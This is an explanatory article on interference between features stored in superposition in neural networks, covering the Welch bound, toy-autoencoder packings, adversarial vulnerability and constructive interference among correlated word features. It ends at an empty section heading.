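# Structured versus random interference between features in superposition

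## What crosstalk is and what would make it random

A neural network layer uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The layer turns each input into a list of m numbers, its activations, and a feature is a property of the input that those numbers record, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so a layer with more than m features must represent some of them with overlapping directions. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others, which researchers call crosstalk, or interference. The guarantees anyone can make about such a network depend a good deal on whether the crosstalk behaves like independent noise or has been arranged by training.

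The present form of the idea comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who trained small networks on artificial data at the AI company Anthropic. In their account each feature has a direction, which is a vector in the space of activations. When feature i is present with value $f_i$, the network adds its direction $w_i$, scaled by $f_i$, to the activations; when the feature is absent, $f_i$ is zero. The activation vector for an input is then

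$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n,$$

where n is the number of features. The whole set of directions is the code.

A model can represent n features in m dimensions, with n larger than m, for two reasons. First, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so there is room for many features if small overlaps are tolerable. Second, features are sparse. Any one text is about very few of the things a text could be about, so only a small number k of the n features are active at once, and the inactive ones cause no interference.

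Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained language model beforehand, so researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. A good reconstruction does not prove that the model uses the dictionary's directions.

### Signal plus crosstalk

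To read feature i, one takes the inner product of the activations with a readout vector $v_i$. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, splits the result into three parts:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j \;+\; \text{residual}.$$

The first term is the signal, and the factor $v_i \cdot w_i$ is the gain of the readout. The sum is the crosstalk, to which each other feature contributes its value times its overlap with the readout, $v_i \cdot w_j$. The residual is the readout's response to anything in the activations that the features do not account for.

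The smallest interesting case is three features represented by unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Every pair has overlap −½. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, and we read each feature along its own direction, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. If all three features are present with equal values, their vectors sum to zero, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is present.

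A readout that reuses the feature directions, as here, is tied. An untied readout has its own vectors. The difference matters because the formula contains overlaps between readouts and directions, not between pairs of directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are neither parallel nor perpendicular. If the cat readout is perpendicular to the happy direction, and the happy readout to the cat direction, both features can be read exactly. This is always possible for two features in two dimensions unless their directions coincide, but with more features than dimensions it is not possible for all of them at once.

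### The least crosstalk a linear readout can have

There is a floor under the average crosstalk, named after Lloyd Welch. For n features in m dimensions, and any linear readout whose gains all equal 1, the mean squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof. The numbers $v_i \cdot w_j$ form an n-by-n matrix, with one row per readout and one column per feature. The diagonal entries are the gains, which each equal 1, so they sum to n. The vectors have m dimensions, so the matrix has rank at most m. The square of such a matrix's diagonal sum is at most m times the sum of all its squared entries, so the squared entries sum to at least n²/m. The diagonal contributes n, which leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives the floor.

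The condition on the gains is essential because dividing a readout by ten divides its crosstalk by ten but shrinks the signal just as much. The three vectors at 120 degrees reach the floor, which for them is ¼, or ½ after taking the square root, so that arrangement is as good as any.

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the floor on the mean squared overlap is 9,000/(1,000 × 9,999), or about 0.0009, which gives a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.030. If the features are instead random unit vectors, each read with its own direction, the mean squared overlap is 1/m, or 0.001, and the root-mean-square is about 0.032. The best possible packing therefore reduces the root-mean-square overlap by at most about 5%. In general, the floor on the mean squared overlap is lower than the random value by a fraction of about m/n, so packing helps much more when there are fewer features per dimension.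 With 2,000 features in the same space, the root-mean-square floor is about 0.022, while the random value is still 0.032.

Even the 5% requires no design, because a random code nearly reaches the floor once the readout accounts for the overlaps. The pseudoinverse readout does this. It is computed from the whole code at once and, with its gains set to 1, is the best linear readout for that code. Borobia and colleagues measured seven random codes this way and found mean squared crosstalk between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times the floor. The trained dictionaries they measured were all further above it. An average overlap close to the minimum is therefore not evidence that a network's features are carefully arranged.

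Sparsity does far more than packing to keep the readings usable. If all 10,000 features were active, with independent values that had mean zero and equal variance, the crosstalk in each reading would have nine times the variance of the signal even at the floor. If only 50 features are active, each at value 1, and the overlaps have random signs, the crosstalk is typically about 0.2, compared with a signal of 1.

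### Four tests

If average overlap is barely different for a random code and the best possible one, we need a more specific definition of "random" and "structured". There are at least four, and a code may look random under one and structured under another.

**Size.** Two codes can have almost the same average overlap but very different largest overlaps. Overlaps between random directions follow a bell curve around zero, and 10,000 features make about 50 million pairs, so the largest overlap will be several times the typical one. In an equiangular tight frame, every overlap has the same magnitude, exactly equal to the floor. Such frames exist only for some combinations of n and m.

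**Sign.** Positive crosstalk inflates a reading and negative crosstalk deflates it. The difference has practical consequences in networks with a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers by zero, since it erases negative crosstalk on an absent feature and lets positive crosstalk through. One might expect a perfectly packed code to have a conspicuous pattern of signs. Mostly it does not. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved that in a real equiangular tight frame with more than m + 1 vectors, at most one vector has overlaps that are predominantly positive or predominantly negative. The sizes in such a code could hardly be more regular, yet a simple count of plus and minus signs would look like coin tossing. (The three vectors at 120 degrees, with nothing but negative overlaps, escape the theorem because there n is exactly m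 + 1.)

**Which pairs overlap.** Shuffling the labels of a random code assigns the same directions to different features. The overlaps keep the same sizes and signs as a collection, but the large ones may now fall on features that never occur together, or on features that nearly always do. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature of a pair is present and the network has to avoid detecting the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network has to avoid reading either at the wrong strength, which they argue is harder. For independent features that each occur with a small probability p, alternating interference arises about in proportion to p and simultaneous interference in proportion to p². When features do not occur independently, their crosstalk can be related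 to the value being read. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, find that crosstalk between sparse, weakly correlated features behaves as unstructured noise, roughly uncorrelated with the feature's own value, whereas crosstalk between strongly correlated features can line up with the signal. Determining which of these holds requires knowledge of the data as well as the directions.

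The effect of crosstalk depends on what the network does with the errors next, including whether they add up or cancel. A random code is drawn once and then fixed, so the same active features produce the same errors every time. Two later components that read the same activations with similar readout vectors will make similar errors, and if their outputs are added, the errors add too. A later layer may instead have weights that subtract an earlier layer's error. The effect also depends on the readout vectors themselves, since heavily overlapping directions do no harm if the readout vectors avoid the overlap, as the cat and happy example shows.

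### How errors add, and what one can then promise

Suppose 50 features are active, each at value 1, and each has an overlap of magnitude 0.032 with some readout. If the signs of the overlaps are independent, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, and the total is typically about √50 × 0.032, or 0.22. If all the signs agree, the total is 50 × 0.032 = 1.6, which is larger than the signal. If the overlaps come in opposite pairs, the total is zero. So with overlaps of the same size, the total of k errors grows like √k if the errors are independent and like k if they are aligned, and it may be close to zero if they are arranged to cancel. A bound on a network's behavior therefore requires an assumption about which of these is happening, and three such assumptions are in use.

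A worst-case bound holds for every allowed input, so it must allow for errors aligning wherever alignment cannot be ruled out. Garg and colleagues proved that if one linear readout is to recover every combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy, the layer's width must grow almost as k². The square arises because, if the layer is too narrow, some readout has overlaps above a certain size with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps share a sign, and an input that activates just those k features makes their errors add up. The guarantee must cover that input even if it never occurs in practice. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had the same difficulty across the components of a small transformer, where the worst-case allowance for errors grew quickly even when the measured errors were small.

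A typical-case bound holds with high probability, over the inputs or over a random draw of the weights. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of k active features out of n, draws the directions at random, and shows that a width proportional to k log n is enough. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, Vompa's condition allows eight active features if every reading must be within ½ of the true value, with values no larger than 1, no other noise and a 1% chance of failure. The same kind of probability estimate, applied to all 50 million pairs of features, guarantees only that no overlap exceeds about 0.21. Adding up worst-case overlaps of that size guarantees this accuracy for only two active features, but it covers every possible pair of them at once.

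In a probabilistic guarantee, what is assumed to be random matters as much as the number. Vompa's guarantee applies to randomly drawn directions, but training does not draw a network's directions at random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fix the code, require only that it be evenly spread with small overlaps, and choose the active features at random. With high probability, they can then correctly identify up to the order of m/log n active features, compared with the order of √m in their worst-case result for equiangular tight frames. This version could in principle apply to a trained code, but it assumes that features occur independently, which the test of which pairs overlap calls into question.

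A heuristic estimate does not come with a guarantee. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from the default that, with no information about how two quantities are related, the average of their product should be estimated as the product of their averages. Mathematicians reason like this about twin primes. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so x and x + 2 should both be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of the two is always even. Once somebody points that out, the estimate changes. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* contrasts this approach with proof, which has to allow for the worst case in every error term, while a heuristic explanation assumes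 there is no structure until someone finds some.

For crosstalk, the default is the square-root rule. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used a version of it for small trained networks with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. They treated the crosstalk as Gaussian noise whose variance is the number of active features times the mean square of their values times the Welch floor. The predicted losses agreed well with those of the trained networks, but were slightly too high once the networks were wide enough to represent every feature. This is good evidence for the default when features are independent and equally common, so that the data has no correlations for training to exploit. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) goes further for networks with random weights, estimating their average output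 from the weights with less computation than running them on sample inputs.

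## Toy autoencoders: packings that make crosstalk removable

In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, training arranges the overlaps so that a simple nonlinear step can delete most of the crosstalk. The features are artificial, so anyone can read their directions straight from the weights. Each input is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The network compresses the list into m activations, h, and then tries to rebuild it, which makes it an autoencoder. Its estimate of feature i is

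$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is a learned constant, the bias. The readout is tied, and training adjusts the directions and biases to minimize the average of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

in which the experimenters choose each weight $I_i$ according to how important feature i should be.

For comparison, they trained a version without the ReLU. It kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data was. In a linear model of this kind, the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the crosstalk it causes.

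With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues show this with five features of differing importance in two dimensions. On dense data, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal (exactly opposite) pairs and drops the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

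As S approaches 1, nearly every input has either one active feature or none. Inputs with no active features only penalize positive biases, so the inputs with one active feature largely determine the arrangement. Suppose directions have length 1, biases are zero, and only feature j is active, with value t. The output for feature j is t, which is correct. The output for every other feature i is ReLU(t × $w_i \cdot w_j$), which is wrong only if the overlap is positive. Only positive overlaps therefore add to the loss on these inputs, so training moves the directions toward arrangements with negative overlaps where possible.

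### Two features on one axis

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single axis with directions +1 and −1, so the one activation is h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is present independently with probability p and has value 1 when present.

If only the first feature is present, h is 1. The first reading is 1, and the ReLU turns the second from −1 into 0, so both are correct. Both readings are also correct if only the second feature is present. If both features are present, h is 0 and both readings are 0, for a squared error of 1 each. This happens with probability p², so the expected total error is 2p². If the network instead gives the first feature the whole axis and drops the second, the error is 1 whenever the second feature is present, or p on average. Sharing the axis therefore gives a lower expected error if p is below ½. At p = 0.05, the expected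 error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sharing, because a network that drops a feature can output the feature's average value instead of zero. The loss from dropping then falls to p(1 − p), and sharing gives a lower loss only when p is below ⅓.

The ReLU is essential here. The best linear readout of the same axis explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, or about 95% at p = 0.05. A linear probe could therefore give a poor score to a feature that the network reads almost perfectly.

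With graded values, a collision erases only part of the signal. It lowers each reading by the smaller of the two values. If the two features have values 0.8 and 0.3, then h is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0, each too low by 0.3.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The best arrangement changes abruptly from dropping a feature to sharing the axis. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly. He found that when sparsity is low and both features matter, the best weights can also be about equal, near 1/√2, so that both features point the same way and cannot be told apart. Negative overlap therefore results from sparse data as well as from the ReLU.

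### Three features in a plane

The three directions at 120 degrees overlap by −½ in each pair. When only one feature is active, all the crosstalk is therefore negative, so the ReLU removes it and the model recovers the feature exactly, for any value.

If two features are active with value 1, each reduces the other's output to ½, while the third feature's output is correctly 0. If their values are unequal, a feature less than half as strong as the other has an output of 0. If all three features are active with equal values, they cancel, and all three outputs are 0.

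A better decoder could fix the failure with two active features, but not the one with three. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by letting the three directions stand for red, green and blue. Adding equal amounts of all three colors doesn't move the point in the plane, so a dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with values (1, ⅔, ⅔). For the same reason, no decoder can tell the fully active input from the empty one. If at most two of the colors are ever present, each point corresponds to only one mixture, so the information needed to recover it is still there.

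If each feature is present independently with probability p and has value 1 when present, the expected total error of the triangle is 1.5p²(1 + p). Two dimensions could instead hold one antipodal pair and one feature on its own axis, for an expected total error of 2p². The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below ⅓.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues then moved to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As they increased the sparsity, the number of features stored per dimension did not rise smoothly. It stayed at two over a wide range, because the features had formed antipodal pairs. To see what each feature was getting, they defined its dimensionality as

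$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. A feature in an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1), or ½. In a triangle, two other features each contribute ¼ to the sum, which gives 1/(1 + ½), or ⅔. The trained features clustered at a handful of such values.

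| Arrangement | Features and dimensions | Overlaps with the others | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | three of −⅓ | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | two of −½ | ⅔ |
| Antipodal pair | 2 in 1 | one of −1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | two of +0.31, two of −0.81 | ⅖ |

Another cluster, at ⅜, came from eight features in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

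Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They prove that the capacities of all the features add up to at most m, and that any code reaching this limit splits into mutually perpendicular blocks, so features in different blocks cause each other no crosstalk. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, the blocks are the small shapes in the table, and a 30-dimensional layer consists of many of them.

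Storing features in antipodal pairs keeps the overlaps small and makes every nonzero overlap negative. With 60 features in 30 dimensions, each feature has one overlap of −1 and 58 of zero, so the mean squared overlap is 1/59, which is exactly the Welch floor. With 60 random directions it would be 1/30. The difference in sign matters much more than this roughly twofold difference in average size. When a single feature is active, none of the other 59 gets a false positive reading in the paired code, while about half of them do in the random code, typically of about 0.18 times the active feature's value.

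At most 2m directions fit in m dimensions without some pair having a positive overlap, and antipodal pairs reach this limit. That is probably part of why the networks stayed at two features per dimension for so long. Five features in a plane exceed the limit, so the pentagon must have some positive overlaps. A single active feature with value 1 makes both of its neighbors read 0.31.

A negative bias can remove these false readings, but it also lowers the true one. The trained networks use a slight negative bias and lengthen the feature directions to compensate, but this cannot correct every value at once. If the bias is just large enough to make the neighbors of a feature with value 1 read 0, and the directions are long enough for that feature to read 1 again, a feature with value ½ reads only 0.28. Past two features per dimension, the ReLU can no longer remove the crosstalk without distorting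 true readings.

### What one can bound when the packing is known

If a code consists only of antipodal pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, with zero biases and features that are never negative, the signs of the interference ensure that no feature can raise another's reading. An absent feature therefore always reads zero, however many others are active. The only possible error is to read a present feature as weaker than it is, or to miss it.

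The readings are also perfect whenever each block contains at most one active feature, even if several features are active across the whole input. With 60 features in 30 antipodal pairs and p = 0.05, three features are active on average, but about 93% of inputs have no pair with both members active, and the network reconstructs those inputs exactly.

A bound based only on the size of the largest overlap doesn't show that this crosstalk is removable. Shi and colleagues note that if at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, the crosstalk in any reading is at most k times the largest overlap in the code. For antipodal pairs, that overlap has magnitude 1, so the bound is k, which is useless even for k = 1. The useful guarantee comes from knowing the signs and which features share a block.

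If the weights are available, a bias can still be guaranteed to remove crosstalk in codes with some positive overlaps. With k active features of value at most 1, the crosstalk in an absent feature's reading is at most the sum of its k largest positive overlaps, so a bias more negative than that sum removes it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyze this kind of readout for larger codes. They restrict features to the values 0 and 1, so that a bias never has to separate weak signals from crosstalk, and require the readout only to identify which features are active. For a randomly drawn code, they prove that one readout succeeds with high probability on every input with up to the order of √(m/log n) active features.

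None of these guarantees hold when too many features in the same block are active. They also depend on knowing the true directions, which can be hard to find even in a toy model. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a retrained toy model again formed antipodal pairs, with cosines of about −0.9999 between the two directions. A sparse autoencoder then merged each pair into one dictionary entry, which matched both directions almost perfectly, apart from sign, but became active for only one of the two features. Removing that entry had no effect on the other feature. A score based on matching directions would count both features as found.

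### How much the arrangement depends on the model

Outside researchers, including groups at Redwood Research and OpenAI, reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt that these networks form such shapes. It is much less certain that other networks do. Elhage and colleagues said some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to their model.

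When they made one of the five pentagon features more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Correlations between features also change the arrangement. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later added that the shapes are often cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer. Real features differ in frequency and importance and often occur together, so neat polygons would be surprising in a language model.

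Changing the task has a larger effect. Scherlis and colleagues trained networks to output a single number, the weighted sum of the squares of the features, using fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares its input. For independent features with mean zero and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2,$$

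where $v_i$ is the importance of feature i and κ is the average fourth power of a feature's value, its kurtosis. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. If κ is above 3, the value for a bell curve, the best solution lets features of middling importance share dimensions. If κ is 3 or less, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. A feature that is present with probability p, and then takes a value spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6.

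The overlaps appear in this loss only as squares, so training favors neither negative nor positive overlaps. Apart from features with their own dimension and features it drops, the network puts all features into one large block rather than several small ones, and each feature in that block can overlap with many others.

Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference in block size to the lengths of the directions. In a large block, capacity can take any fractional value, but each direction's squared length has to be proportional to its capacity. The best solution in their model already has that proportion, so using one large block doesn't make it worse. Small blocks restrict the lengths less but require the capacities within each block to add up to a whole number, which seems to be a better tradeoff for the autoencoder.

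Sparse data is enough to produce superposition in both models, but a ReLU can delete the resulting crosstalk only if the loss also treats the two signs differently. Anyone using the guarantees above has to check the signs in their own network.

### Inputs chosen to exploit the overlaps

These packings rely on sparsity for their low error on ordinary inputs. An attacker can instead make small changes to many features at once, in whatever combination does the most harm. The changed input is an adversarial example if the overall change is small and makes the network's output wrong, even though the right answer should stay the same.

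For a known packing, we can calculate how far an attacker can change one reading. Suppose the feature directions have length 1 and the attacker can change the vector of feature values by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Without overlaps, a reading can change by at most ε. With overlaps, the attacker can raise the features that overlap positively with the target and lower those that overlap negatively, so that their contributions add up. The reading can then change by up to ε/√D, where D is the target's dimensionality, and the ReLU never makes a change larger. The squared error can therefore be up to 1/D times as large as without superposition, which is 2 times for an antipodal pair and 2.5 times for a pentagon. Negative overlaps don't protect the reading, because the attacker can make feature values negative, which they never are in the training data.

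This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' measurements. They allowed input changes up to one tenth as long as the average input and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time, and attacked them by following the gradient of the loss instead of calculating the best attack on each feature. Vulnerability again rose with superposition but dipped sharply where the features formed antipodal pairs. They conjecture that some patterns of overlap are less exposed than others, but don't explain the dip further. One possible reason is that the ReLU lets through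 at most one of the two readings in a pair, so an attack that disturbs both shows up in only one.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by training networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the example they examined most closely, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. The robust networks were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, which is more evidence that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

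In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) looked for the mechanism in the same toy model and found that adversarial training makes the network drop features. In the clearest experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training dropped no features at the two highest levels.

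The settings nearly guarantee this clean result. At 90% sparsity, a typical input contains about three strong features with values near 5.7, so its length is a little under 10. An attack one tenth as long has a length a little under 1, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. The attack can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, whatever the geometry, so storing weak features helps little.

Elimadi also reports that, for features of equal strength, those that survive adversarial training have overlaps summing to nearly −1, and takes this as a sign of antipodal pairs. But the overlaps in a triangle, a tetrahedron or a regular pentagon also sum to −1, because the directions in each shape add up to zero. The sum shows that the surviving features are in balanced arrangements, but not which ones. The finding that robust networks store fewer features is better supported, although Elimadi chose the range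 of sparsity levels because the effect was consistent there.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a sharper test using a task with a definite right answer. Each input contained evidence for each of n classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence, so the experimenters could recompute it after any change to the input. The networks had to pass the evidence through m < n dimensions, and they got more than 95% of ordinary inputs right.

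A formula gives the best attack on these linear networks. To move the answer from one class to another, the attacker changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the two classes' directions. Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of zero. The agreement is not very surprising, since a linear network's gradient is built from the same overlaps. The control experiment, which used as many dimensions as classes, is more informative. Those networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested, because without overlaps an attack could change the network's answer only by changing the right answer too.

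Stevinson and colleagues then tried attacks designed for one network on another trained from a different random start. With seven classes in two dimensions and independent inputs, 5% of the attacks carried over. When inputs are independent, the order of the directions around the circle is random, so an attack whose errors add up in one network has errors that cancel in another. When the inputs were correlated so that every network learned the same order, 98% carried over. Rotating the whole code does not affect whether attacks carry over, because it leaves all the overlaps unchanged. An attacker therefore does not need a network's weights if the training data determines its overlaps.

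Evidence from image classifiers is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs in ten classes, with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between the ten class directions to predict how strongly each successful attack would push toward each class, excluding the original class and the target. The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Attacks still succeeded at ten dimensions, so crosstalk between classes cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. The networks with two dimensions also classified poorly, with 59% accuracy compared with 89% for those with ten.

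A network can have this problem without a deliberately narrow layer. With strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the activations occupied about 6 effective dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an older image classifier, trained to resist attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active dictionary entries, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, as we would expect if those versions contained less superposition. This evidence is indirect because anything else that made the activations easier to compress would have the same effect. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack barely changed it.

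That increase matters for any bound that assumes few active features. For example, a guarantee that holds for up to 150 active features would cover the average clean image in this network but not the average strongly attacked one. Covering attacked images too would require bounding the effect of the perturbation directly, as the ε/√D calculation does for a toy model. That requires knowing the overlaps between the network's actual features, which nobody knows for ResNet18.

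## Text features that occur together: crosstalk that helps

In most of the toy networks so far, features occurred independently, so crosstalk from one feature carried no information about another. But a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, so a network trained on text can use one word as evidence for the other. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on text and found that it does this through overlaps between features, which push the readings of many words toward their correct values. This is called constructive interference.

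The inputs come from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions. Its value is 1 if the word appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. Each input is a bag of words, which leaves out word order. The training set had about 1.6 million of these inputs. A linear network without the ReLU provides a baseline.

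### When crosstalk carries the signal

Suppose two words always appear together and their feature values, f₁ and f₂, are always equal. One dimension is then enough to represent both. If each word has the direction 1/√2, the activation is (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and each reading is ½f₁ + ½f₂. Both readings are exactly right, and half of each is crosstalk from the other word.

The general result comes from the linear baseline. Let P be the n-by-n matrix of overlaps, with $P_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j$, and let $f_i$ now stand for a feature's deviation from its average, since the best bias simply adds the averages back. The reading of feature i is

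$$\hat f_i = P_{ii} f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij} f_j.$$

Because P has rank at most m, the readings always lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. A classical result about linear autoencoders says that the squared error is smallest when P is the orthogonal projector onto the m directions in which the data vary most, called the top principal components. A projector leaves every vector in its subspace unchanged. If all the data lie in that subspace, $\hat f_i = f_i$ for every input, and subtracting the signal term gives

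$$\sum_{j \neq i} P_{ij} f_j = (1 - P_{ii})\, f_i.$$

The crosstalk on each feature is then a fixed fraction of the feature's own value, and the reading for an absent feature is exactly zero however many others are active. The fraction can be large. A feature's own share of its reading is its diagonal entry in the projector. These entries add up to the projector's rank m, so they average m/n across n features. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, crosstalk makes up nine tenths of a typical feature's reading.

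Whether overlaps help depends on the data. If we shorten the three directions at 120 degrees to length √⅔, their overlaps form a projector, with ⅔ on the diagonal and −⅓ elsewhere. Suppose every text contains exactly one of three equally common words. The word that is present deviates from its average by ⅔, and the other two by −⅓. The reading for the present word is ⅔ × ⅔ + 2 × (−⅓) × (−⅓) = ⅔, which matches its deviation without any ReLU. For independent features, the same triangle produced errors that the ReLU had to remove.

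Real text only approximately fits in a small subspace, so the crosstalk equals $(1 - P_{ii}) f_i$ minus an error $\varepsilon_i$, the part of feature i that lies outside the subspace. The total squared error, averaged over the data, is the variance that the top m components leave out. Crosstalk becomes more useful as the variance is concentrated in fewer components.

Elhage and colleagues also experimented with correlated features but did not find this effect. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The earlier experiments correlated features only in pairs, which left substantial variance in every component, so a projector would have made the two features in each pair indistinguishable.

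### Filtering crosstalk or using it

A network with a ReLU can either filter out crosstalk or use it. To filter it out, the network must read each feature at full strength from its own direction, so each direction needs a length of about 1, and the squared lengths of all n directions add up to about n. In a projector, the squared length of direction i is $P_{ii}$, and these add up to m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with filtering and 200 with a projector.

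Weight decay penalizes this total, so it favors the projector, especially when m is much smaller than n. This comparison gives a tendency, not a threshold, because it assumes that the projector reconstructs the data well enough and because a network can also reduce its weights by dropping features.

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features arranged like the months of a year. To generate each input, they picked a time of year and then turned each month on or off at random, with months close to that time more likely to be on. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circle as the linear one. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it switched to antipodal pairs and filtered out the crosstalk. With 12, every feature had its own dimension. The switch probably came at 6 because 12 features in antipodal pairs need at least 6 dimensions.

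On the Wikipedia data, the experimenters mapped the word directions with UMAP, which places points on a plane so that near neighbors stay close. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. Within the science cluster, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller groups. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the experimenters added weight decay, as expected from the weight argument. They judged the clusters by eye, although two other mapping methods also showed them.

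Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, still formed meaningful clusters. The network had placed them near related words without giving them enough capacity to be told apart reliably.

The months are a clearer case. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the 12 months form a circle in the top two principal components of their raw features. The directions that a 1,000-dimensional network learned for the months form the same circle. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance in the month features, although no two months had perpendicular directions. The directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" point toward those of the months they appear with. "December" therefore raises the reading of "Christmas", while a passage that mentions all 12 months barely changes it, because contributions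 from opposite sides of the circle cancel.

The network recovers some words almost entirely from context. Its output for "Beatles" is near zero when that is the only active word, yet it explained more than half of the word's variance on held-out text. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words brought the output closer to 1. When those words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false output. The network thus both uses and filters crosstalk for the same word, but it misses "Beatles" in an unusual context.

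How common each mechanism is depends on the words. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted the overlapping words for which a decoder could explain at least half the variance. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 required a nonlinear one. The simple projector therefore describes only a minority of the vocabulary. These counts don't measure how many words benefit from crosstalk, because a word like "Beatles" can need both helpful crosstalk and a nonlinear filter.

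### Overlaps that follow from the text

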